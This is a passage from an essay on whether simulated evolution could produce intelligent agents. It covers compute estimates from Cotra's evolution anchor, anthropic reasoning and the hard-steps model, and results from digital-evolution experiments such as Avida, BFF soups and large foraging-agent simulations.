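The energy requirement is even harder to meet. A computer as efficient as the brain would need 2 × 10²⁷ joules to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 500 years of Erdil's solar energy budget. At the Landauer limit, the same computation would use less than a tenth of one year's budget, so physics doesn't rule it out. But the computers would have to be thousands of times more efficient than brains, and nobody knows how to build them.

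### Why an upper bound is not a forecast

A better method than evolution's may need far less computation, so none of this shows that sophisticated agents are decades away. Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP was one of six, and she gave it a weight of 10 per cent. The median requirements for the other five ranged from about 10²⁸ to 10³⁸ FLOP. The evolution anchor alone would have implied an even chance of transformative AI by about 2090, nearly 40 years later than her overall forecast.

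The figure of 10⁴¹ may not be an upper bound. Cotra put the probability that the methods of 2020 would need more at about 10 per cent. Environments could require additional computation, and Erdil thinks that allowing for luck in our own evolution could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude. Extra computation would not solve Lin's problem, which is that nobody knows which designs to search.

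How much computation a better-designed search would save is the largest uncertainty. The smallest saving that Shulman and Bostrom mentioned, 5 orders of magnitude, would reduce Cotra's total to 10³⁶ FLOP, which is 13 years away at fivefold growth a year. A saving of 10 orders of magnitude would reduce it to 10³¹ FLOP, which is 6 years away.

A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP. Koza's 28.8-day run on a thousand machines would have reached that if each machine had performed only 4 million operations per second, which is very slow even for an old computer. If such an efficient search is possible, nobody has come close to finding it. But if the starting estimate uses the most detailed model of neurons, the same saving would leave 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's training used, so a claimed saving is hard to interpret without the starting estimate.

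The theory of selection gives a rough idea of how much computation a search might need. Under Hledík, Barton and Tkačik's limit, a population of 10,000 could fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity in about a million generations. If each individual had a brain as powerful as a person's and each test lasted a simulated year, the search would take 10¹⁰ tests and about 3 × 10³² FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude less than Cotra's total.

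That is close to a best case, because the stored information might not amount to a mind, and someone would have to supply a fitness function that kept rewarding the right changes. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the 10⁴¹ comes from evolution's enormous populations, which an engineer might not need.

### How the Biological Anchors forecast has fared

Cotra's report is the best test so far of forecasting AI from computation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the report's late forecast date mainly to underestimating the growth of "effective" computation, which counts both additional computing power and methods that use it better. Effective computation grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied a factor of only 3.6.

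Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. Her main source was a study of image recognition from 2012 to 2019, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad task. Improvements at the frontier made computation about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected a gain of about 30 per cent. She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

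When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of Tom Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030. This recalculation used hindsight, so it doesn't show that the method works. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that models based on computation now generally centre on the 2030s. A recent large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues also warn that nobody has independently validated the influential models, and that the field has no resolved forecasts to check them against.

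The record is even weaker evidence about the evolution anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead of Cotra's 10⁴¹, but the difference hardly affects its argument. It finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that a model using only the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days, would have given nearly the same date. Cotra's figure for evolution could therefore have been wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing her forecast much. Progress since 2020 did not test that figure either, because it came from gradient descent on human data.

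## Whether evolution was likely to produce intelligence

All the estimates of evolution's computation are based on Earth, where evolution did produce intelligence. If most planets with life never produce it, repeating the search once would probably fail. If only one such planet in a thousand does, engineers would need about a thousand runs on average, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

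We can't infer from our own history how often evolution produces intelligence. Every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced it, whether this happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't. But we could never have found ourselves on a planet where no intelligence evolved, so the same inference about intelligence is suspect.

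### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Suppose the universe contains exactly two planets with life. Either intelligence is easy to evolve and both planets produce a civilisation, or it is hard and only one does. Every civilisation has the same population, and the other evidence makes the two theories equally likely. You live in a civilisation and know nothing about the other planet. How likely is it that intelligence is easy to evolve?

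Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. On both theories, all of those beings live on planets where intelligence evolved. Finding yourself on such a planet is therefore equally likely either way, so the probability stays at one half.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are twice as many observers, so the odds that it is easy rise to two to one, a probability of two thirds. SIA gives a different answer from SSA because it depends on the number of observers in your situation rather than their proportion among all observers.

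The disagreement is small with only two planets, but it grows with the gap between the theories. Shulman and Bostrom compare an "easy" theory, on which most planets with life produce intelligence, with a "hard" theory, on which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Under SIA, our existence multiplies the odds in favor of the easy theory by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if biologists found evidence that made the hard theory a trillion trillion times more probable, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard theory is false.

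SIA combined with our observations may suggest that intelligence is moderately difficult to evolve, rather than as easy as possible. If it usually appeared early and then spread between the stars, few observers would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens. Shulman and Bostrom also report an inference by Katja Grace. If civilisations are common but none has reached us, something must stop them, and powerful AI should be good at overcoming obstacles to interstellar travel. The absence of visible aliens is then some evidence against AI that powerful, though how much depends on what else could explain it.

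Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that, under SIA, the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve is secure. But SIA has strange consequences elsewhere. Anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. It also seems wrong to settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. People who reject SIA for these reasons need evidence from Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom find that, under SSA, this evidence is mixed, and perhaps moderately supports the premise.

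### Intelligence that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees that every innovation necessary for our intelligence appeared at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them appeared a second time or in animals that are not our ancestors. Cases where an innovation evolved repeatedly are therefore evidence, not explained by this bias, that it was likely to evolve.

The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature, yet octopuses evolved a larger nervous system for their body size than fish or reptiles, along with good memory, visual communication and tool use. Our lineage split from that of crows and ravens about 300 million years ago, and crows deceive thieves to protect their food stores. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, have some sense of number.

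This makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a primitive nervous system to an animal that learns well and uses tools. But it may have needed luck to produce the right kind of primitive nervous system. Nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and some obscure feature of the early ones may have made all the later brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had.

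Repeated evolution also can't show how likely the last step was, because no other living species has human-level intelligence. An octopus brain may work in a way that natural selection can't extend much further. But the lack of other species at our level is only weak evidence that the last step was hard, because the first species to take it may prevent others from following. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still dispute whether we did this to the Neanderthals.

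Pre-emption by humans can't explain why no technological species appeared long before us. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why one could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, and so considers the human step unlikely. However, a step can be rare because it is seldom advantageous. Klotz notes that the human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, which is a waste in a stable environment. Engineers need not select against that energy use. But if the step was rare because the right design is hard to find, changing the selection criteria may not be enough to produce intelligence.

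### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution is also evidence. Intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter asked why the time intelligence took to evolve should be so close to the total time the planet is habitable, when the first seems to depend on biology and the second on how stars burn.

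If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve than a planet has, we should have appeared early. It would be a coincidence if the two times were about equal. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer. In that case, time runs out on most planets before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it usually does so late.

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the mathematics. A hard step is an evolutionary change so improbable that it would not be expected within the window T during which a planet is habitable. Suppose that intelligence requires just one. The chance is tiny and about the same in every year, so on the rare planet where the step happens in time, it is as likely to happen early as late, and on average it comes halfway through. If intelligence requires two steps in order, their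 dates on successful planets are like two points dropped at random on a line, which on average divide it into three equal parts. In general, n hard steps divide the window into n + 1 parts, each with an average length of

T / (n + 1)

The last part is the time left after the final step. If T is 5.4 billion years and n is 5, then on average the steps are 0.9 billion years apart and the final one comes 0.9 billion years before the end.

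The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the steps. On successful planets, a step that would normally take 50 billion years comes just as soon as one that would normally take 50 trillion. Hanson (1998) makes the same point in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. People have one hour to pick five locks in order, and we hear only about those who succeed. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The two easy locks still take about as long as usual, but a typical successful person opens the other three in 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, so nobody could tell from those times which of the three was hardest.

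The number of planets that succeed depends on both the difficulty of the steps and the length of the window. The chance of completing n hard steps in a window of length T is proportional to Tⁿ, so with five steps, doubling the window makes success 32 times as likely. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) draws a parallel with cancer, which typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell line. Researchers have confirmed this kind of power law in the timing of cancers and sometimes use it to estimate the number of mutations.

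Carter at first assumed a window of ten billion years, the Sun's expected lifetime, which implied only one or two hard steps. When climate research lowered the estimate of the remaining time to about a billion years, he raised the number of steps to between four and eight. His best fit was five, or six if life began on Mars. His candidates for the steps were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and human intelligence.

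The model also implies that selection effects can hide only a limited amount of luck. Among planets that complete all n steps within the habitable period T, the fraction that finish by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. If Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, about 21 per cent of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did if there were seven steps, but fewer than one in a billion would if there were a hundred. The evolution of the human brain is therefore very unlikely to have required hundreds of lucky steps in sequence.

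The same reasoning applies to shorter periods. If human intelligence was the last of six hard steps, the dates of the other five are scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is below 1 per cent. The chance is about 49 per cent for the 560 million years since the ancestor we share with octopuses. We therefore can't determine from timing alone whether the evolution of brains included another hard step, and must rely mainly on the evidence from octopuses and crows.

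Even these limits assume that evolutionary steps are never undone. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, consider disasters that can undo them. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps cluster closer to the present, and the last 500 million years could contain hard steps that researchers have overlooked.

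### The case that intelligent life is rare

Carter's argument doesn't establish how improbable the steps were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, estimate this from the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sex and human intelligence. They start out almost completely uncertain about how long each transition typically takes, giving equal probability to each order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They then update on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that humans wouldn't exist to observe those dates if any transition had failed.

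The table gives their results when life begins 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei 1.8 billion and sex 1.2 billion.

| Chance that an Earth-like planet completes all four transitions in time | Probability before the dates | Probability after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

The dates count strongly against fast transitions. If a transition took a billion years on Earth, it probably doesn't typically take a million. But they hardly count against slow ones, because a transition that typically takes 10¹⁵ years would look the same to those who evolved after it as one that typically takes 10¹². Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' estimate of how rare intelligence is therefore depends heavily on the maximum transition time they assume at the start. They calculate that, with three transitions,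 even a 10 per cent probability that more than one in ten planets like Earth produce intelligence would require a maximum of about 40 billion years for each transition. They consider such a limit unreasonable when so little is known about how the transitions happened.

Finding a second, independent origin of life would overturn their result for that step, because our existence doesn't require life to start twice. Accepting SIA would also overturn it, as they acknowledge, because SIA effectively rules out the very slow rates, which would leave the universe with hardly any observers.

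### The challenge from Earth's history

Mills and colleagues question the evidence that the steps were improbable. They find that the gaps between five popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, close to what the model predicts. But the main reason for calling each step improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, and they offer other explanations for that.

Some innovations may have evolved more than once without leaving a trace. Plants and algae can photosynthesize because their ancestors absorbed bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long believed that this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about this second case. The first organisms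 to evolve an innovation can also prevent others from evolving it, either by occupying the niche or by changing the environment. For example, early life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for us. Complex cells and animals need oxygen, and the air contained little of it for the first half of Earth's history. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level, which the air reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through the planet's history. They say they have not falsified the hard-steps model, only built a testable alternative.

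Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already considered oxygen. When they allowed two late transitions to begin only after oxygen or land animals had appeared, fast rates became more probable, but over 60 per cent of the probability was still on rates so slow that fewer than one planet in 10¹² succeeds. This result again depends on their starting range, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that range.

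Watson's compromise seems more useful. He keeps the hard steps but adds periods in which the next step is impossible because the planet is still changing. If these delays total Δ, the last step comes on average at

(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

Four hard steps best fit the timing of our arrival if the window is 5.7 billion years and there are no delays. If delays took up 1.5 billion years, the best fit is two or three, including the human one. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a response to Mills and colleagues, still finds that three to nine hard steps explain most of the facts reasonably well, though there could be fewer if delays took up some of the time.

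Astronomers may be able to test part of this disagreement by looking for oxygen on other planets. Watson argues that oxygen-producing photosynthesis was probably a hard step, so telescopes should almost never find a planet whose air contains oxygen made by life. If Mills and colleagues are right, such planets should be common among those where life began and the surface stayed habitable for long enough. Oxygen can form without life, so finding it alone would not be enough, but finding it together with methane would be strong evidence of photosynthesis.

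### Which steps engineers would have to repeat

A hard step slows artificial selection only if engineers have to repeat it and cannot build its result by hand. Most of the proposed hard steps don't meet both conditions. A computer can copy a program with one command, so engineers don't have to wait for something like the origin of life. Electricity replaces photosynthesis, and a few lines of code can mix the features of two parents as sex does. Shulman notes that engineers don't need multicellular bodies either, because they already have computers.

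Intelligent life could therefore be extremely rare, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue, without AI being much harder to produce. Engineers can skip three of their four transitions. And if Mills and colleagues are right, a lack of oxygen accounts for much of the time evolution took, and computers don't need oxygen.

The early nervous system is a less certain case. Engineers can write simulated neurons by hand, and models of single neurons predict real ones well, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that the models may have subtle flaws that matter. They also point out that the timing evidence can't rule out that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets but usually have a design that can't grow into human-level intelligence, and that animals with this design then prevent a better one from evolving. Engineers could also get stuck with a poor design, though they can start again more easily.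 They can also examine the brains of living animals, which have whatever lucky feature made later intelligence possible.

The human step is the one engineers are most likely to have to repeat if they rely on selection from scratch. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest it could have been very hard if language needed a combination of genetic variants that were useless separately, because selection could not have assembled them one at a time. With 40 variants, each present or absent at random, the right combination would turn up about once in a trillion tries. Others think language evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did, in which case a simulation could follow a similar path.

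Even if engineers had to repeat some hard steps, simulated evolution would have an advantage over evolution on a planet, because a simulation doesn't have to stop when a star would make its planet uninhabitable. Suppose there are two hard steps, each of which typically takes a thousand times as long as a planet's habitable window. Only about one planet in two million would complete both in time. A simulation that keeps running and doesn't lose the first step would need 2,000 windows on average, or 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP if each window takes 10⁴¹. That is still far from feasible, but it is a thousandth of the computation needed if every failure meant restarting from the beginning. If a step were as improbable as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, this reduction would not be enough.

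The position of the hard steps also affects what progress researchers would see. Shulman warns that if the last hard step came before the first brains, AI might go from the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee to the level of a person with little warning. If the step to human intelligence was hard, selection from scratch could produce agents as capable as crows and then make no further progress for a very long time.

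## What selection from scratch has produced in simulated worlds

Nobody has yet evolved anything as capable as a crow in a simulation that began from scratch. Such a simulation uses no trained model and starts with random networks, random programs or a simple hand-written program that copies itself. The best results include programs that do logic, simulated bodies that swim, and agents that travel between water and land to collect food. Many runs take only hours. However, runs tend to stop producing anything new, and researchers disagree about why.

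### Early digital organisms

In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program that copied itself and released it into Tierra, a simulated world where programs compete for memory and processor time. The copying was imperfect, so the programs varied. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the only selective pressure was to copy quickly. Programs became shorter because short programs take less time to copy. Some became shorter still by running their neighbours' copying instructions instead of their own. Nobody had designed these programs, which Ray called parasites.

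Tierra showed that programs can evolve, but evolution there mostly made them simpler. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims got more elaborate results by selecting for specific goals. He evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world, along with the networks that moved their joints, and scored them on tasks such as swimming, walking and following a light. Some moved strikingly like animals, though each was good only at the task Sims had selected it for.

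Avida, which the physicist Christoph Adami and two colleagues created in 1993, resembles Tierra but gives programs extra processor time for doing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complex ability evolves. Their ancestor program had 50 instructions and could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. Its descendants received strings of 32 bits and ran faster if they output the correct result of applying any of nine logic functions to them.

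The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one built-in logic operation, NAND, and EQU needs at least five NAND operations. The reward doubled with each additional NAND a function required, so the simplest functions made a program run twice as fast and EQU made it run 32 times as fast.

The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. With 26 possible instructions in each position, one particular sequence of 19 would come up by chance about once in 8 × 10²⁶ tries, although other sequences also work. Selection found EQU often, but only when easier functions also paid:

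| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was necessary, because populations still evolved EQU when one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward. The routes to EQU were also indirect. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, the mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. EQU disappeared when they reversed that mutation, so a search that rejected every harmful change would have missed this route.

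The populations that earned nothing for simpler functions were like the bacteria taking IQ tests in Clune's example. Lenski and colleagues could order their tests by difficulty because the number of NAND operations a function needs is a rough measure of how hard it is. Nobody has a comparable scale for planning or coping with unfamiliar problems.

Avida's rewards for logic also run out once a program performs all nine functions. POET, the 2019 program from Clune's group, avoids this by generating new obstacle courses as it runs. It keeps only courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for its simulated two-legged walkers. Walkers trained from the start on some of these courses could not cross them, but walkers that had first learned on other courses could. This supports Clune's view that the best route to a skill may be indirect. But POET still selects for success at a task that people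 specified in advance, as *TerraLingua* (2026) points out, and its walkers learn only to walk.

### Programs that begin to copy themselves

Tierra and Avida start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one could arise by itself. The experiment started with a "soup" of 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a very simple language called BFF. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and separated the halves again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner while running, and the computer did not score the results.

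In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. They concluded that the self-copying programs arose mostly from programs modifying themselves and each other, rather than from random changes.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, revised this conclusion. The original experiment could detect a self-copying program only after it had taken over, but the team now had a test that could identify the first one to appear. They compared the soup with simple random guessing:

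| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, useful bytes made more likely | 94,000 |

The soup found self-copying programs faster than naive guessing did, but much more slowly than guessing with well-chosen odds. People who understood what a self-copying program needs chose those odds, which made guessing about 300 times faster. This is a small but clear example of how much search an engineer's knowledge can save. Programs had to interact for a self-copier to spread, but one could appear without any interaction. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search.

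The programming language mattered too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction. No self-copier appeared even after billions of executions, although one they wrote by hand could take over the soup. Their shortest SUBLEQ self-copier was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant in which a self-copier could be as short as 25 bytes, but none appeared there either.

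Anyone trying to produce agents can skip the origin of copying, since an engineer can write a self-copying program. The changes that follow matter more, and so far they have been modest. In one version of the experiment, the self-copiers kept changing but remained broadly similar.

### Sixty thousand agents without a reward

The programs in these soups have almost no environment to act in. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, evolved agents that have to find food. Their simulation had more than 60,000 agents at a time on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, while two earlier simulations they discuss had at most 128 and 256.

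Each agent has its own neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters that start out random. The network never changes during the agent's life, and the simulation uses no reward or gradient descent. An agent that has collected enough resources can produce a copy of itself, and the simulator adds a small random change to every parameter in the copy.

Agents need water, energy and biomass to survive and reproduce. Biomass is the material from which the simulator builds new agents, and the total amount never changes. A dead agent leaves whatever it was carrying on the cell where it died. At each step an agent can rest, turn, move forward one cell, eat, attack or reproduce.

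One of the worlds, Beach, has both sea and dry land. Early on, the agents on land die of thirst while those in the water multiply. Some of the agents in the water wander ashore, can't find their way back and die, so biomass gradually moves from the sea to the land. In a typical run on a 256-by-256 grid, agents that could sense only their own condition and the resources in their own cell had moved almost all the biomass to land by step 125,000. The last agent died at about step 185,000, although there was still plenty of food on land.

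Agents with a compass, which tells them which of four directions they are facing, can escape this trap. In a comparable run, some of them began at about step 150,000 to walk inland, eat the biomass left by the dead and return to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived for all 2 million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining. They count it as present if the loose biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak. They ran each combination of world size and compass four times:

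| World size (cells) | Agents at the start | Mining, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mining, without compass | Died out, without compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
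| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs are too few to say much about any one row, but a larger set of 192 runs showed the same pattern. Populations on the 128-by-128 grid died out at about 25 times the rate of those on the 512-by-512 grid. Mining appeared at about six times the rate on the larger grid. A compass raised the rate of mining by a factor of about 35, though the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 89.

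Larger worlds support larger populations, which produce more mutations and are less likely to die out by chance. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that a large population is less likely to be "wiped out by something pathological early on". A successful variant also takes longer to spread across a large world, which gives other variants more time to develop.

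The number of agents at the start hardly mattered. On the 256-by-256 grid, populations starting with 128 and 8,192 agents reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps because the food supply limited both. The amount of food did affect how often mining evolved.

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether one large world is equivalent to many small ones by dividing the same total area and number of agents into 4, 16 or 64 worlds. Mining evolved in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the 64 small ones, where many populations died out. The size of a world therefore affects what happens inside it. Still, mining does sometimes evolve in small worlds, so someone who needs only one successful population could run many small worlds and keep the best.

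Vision helped agents in Ocean, a simulated world where they could attack each other. Agents that saw a 7-by-7 patch around them moved less and ate more than blind ones. On the largest grid, the average population was about 63,000 with vision and 23,000 without. Agents with vision attacked less often but killed 0.73 agents per attack, compared with 0.24 for blind agents.

The largest Beach runs took about 10 hours for 2 million steps on one H100, an Nvidia chip used to train AI. The largest Ocean runs with vision were slower, at a rate of about 14 hours per 2 million steps, and the researchers stopped them at 1.7 million. At two operations per parameter per step, all the agents' networks in one of those runs performed about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting the computation needed to simulate the world. That is a hundred-billionth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Cotra's estimate of the computation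 performed by evolution is 2 × 10²⁵ times the networks' total.

### What the agents lack

The agents have no memory. Each action depends only on what the agent senses at that moment, plus some randomness, so an agent can't remember where it saw food or how long it has been walking. It also can't learn from mistakes, because its network is fixed at birth.

Mining may not require planning, although it looks as if it does. An agent could follow a simple rule, such as walking inland when it has plenty of water and towards the sea when it runs low. Results from other terrains fit this explanation. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads to water, and mining evolved in all eight populations with a compass. Around a lake or a channel, no such simple rule works, and mining evolved in only five of eight. A better test of planning would be to move the water during an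 agent's life and see whether the agent could find it again.

There is also no evidence that the agents model themselves. The simulator gives each agent its age, health and stores as inputs at every step, and an agent can respond to a low value without representing anything else about itself. To show that an agent has a model of its abilities, researchers would need evidence that it can, for example, predict how far it can walk with the water it is carrying.

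Selection can produce memory when the design of the agents allows it. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms* describes Avida programs that evolved a way to count their steps. The researchers had not set a task that required measuring distance, and the result surprised them. Bejjani and colleagues left memory out of their networks to keep them small and the experiment simple, so their work did not test what selection could do with it.

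They suggest that evolution in rich environments may be a natural pathway to increasingly intelligent agents. Their results show that a larger world makes one simple foraging strategy much more reliable, but don't come close to showing that an even larger world would produce planning. Walsman says "we don't know yet" whether evolving a virtual octopus or bird would require something as large as the whole world or just a small, well-designed environment.

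### How researchers measure levelling off

Evolution on Earth has kept producing new and more complex forms for billions of years. Researchers call this open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that researchers don't fully agree on how to define it and that some measures make sense only in Avida.

The simplest way to measure whether evolution has levelled off is to count the different kinds of organism that have appeared so far. It has levelled off if successive periods of a thousand steps add 100 new kinds, then 10, then 1, but not if each period adds 100. But random mutation can produce new kinds forever even if none is better at anything. In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau and his colleagues therefore proposed comparing a simulation with a "shadow" copy in which survival is random. A kind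 counts as an adaptation only if it persists longer than chance would explain.

Size is an unreliable measure of complexity, so complexity must be measured separately. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) study patterns of coloured cells that compete for space on a grid. A fixed formula gives each pattern an arbitrary score, and when two patterns compete, the one with the higher score copies itself over the other. The patterns stay compact in small worlds, but huge ones can suddenly take over when the grid grows from about 300 to 320 cells on a side.

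This growth comes partly from how the program chooses competitors. It picks an occupied cell at random, so it selects a pattern of 100 cells 100 times as often as a pattern of one cell. Large patterns therefore get more chances to copy themselves, whether or not their size is useful for anything else, and a graph of size could make progress look greater than it is. Even a perfect measure could not show whether a run that was still producing new forms when it stopped would soon have levelled off.

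### Rival explanations for levelling off

Some researchers blame simple environments. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, notes that robots usually evolve in a fixed arena with a few simple features, whereas animals face changing seasons and other evolving species. Once a robot has mastered the arena, selection has little left to favour. Yampolskiy dismissed this explanation, but Avida supports it, because the researchers' list of rewards limits which skills benefit its organisms.

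Other evolving organisms can make an environment richer without anyone designing new tasks. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, parasites in Avida take processor time from hosts that perform the same logic functions as they do. A host can escape by performing different functions, until a parasite evolves to match them. This contest led to more complex traits.

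Horiguchi and Sayama tested something similar by changing which patterns compete and how. They used a grid 100 cells wide and ran each setting 30 times. Patterns grew larger when they competed only with others fairly near them. The number of different patterns was highest when about 40 per cent of contests depended on the particular pair rather than on each pattern's own score. When every contest depended on the pair, patterns stayed small because no pattern was reliably better than the rest. So interaction between organisms seems to help only if some traits are also useful against most opponents.

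Another explanation is that the experiments are too small. Winfield describes one that used three swimming robots and ten generations to study how fish evolved backbones. The robots started with a flexible tail whose stiffness could vary, so the experiment could only improve a backbone, not produce the first one. Bejjani and colleagues provide the best evidence that scale matters, at least for whether a behaviour appears reliably. They also found that the right network size depends on the size of the world. On the 256-by-256 grid, all populations with the smallest networks died out, as did half of those with the largest. On the 512-by-512 grid, mining evolved reliably with both.

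*Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) varied the number of neural cellular automata competing in each world. These are patterns whose cells each use a small network to respond to their neighbours. Worlds with more competitors kept more novelty late in training. But the comparison covered only three, five and seven competitors, with three runs each, and the score the researchers tracked included novelty itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen without a preference for novelty.

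Complexity does not always require a larger population. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) finds that small populations in Avida can also become complex, by a different route. A larger population may not help at all if the environment is the limit, because even a million times as many Avida programs would have only nine logic functions to evolve.

The remaining explanation concerns the encoding, which is how a genome describes an organism. With a direct encoding, each number in the genome sets one feature, so lengthening all four legs of a simulated animal takes four separate mutations, and the animal may limp until it has them all. An indirect encoding contains rules for building the body, as DNA does, so a single mutation can lengthen all four legs. According to Winfield, most studies of evolving robots use direct encodings.

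Some evolved structures also make later evolution easier. Winfield describes an experiment in which Clune and two colleagues evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of a tiny artificial retina. Selecting only for performance produced tangled networks that adapted slowly to new environments. When the researchers also selected for fewer connections, the networks evolved separate modules and adapted faster. A search can therefore stall because of the structure it has already evolved, even when there is still plenty to learn in its environment.

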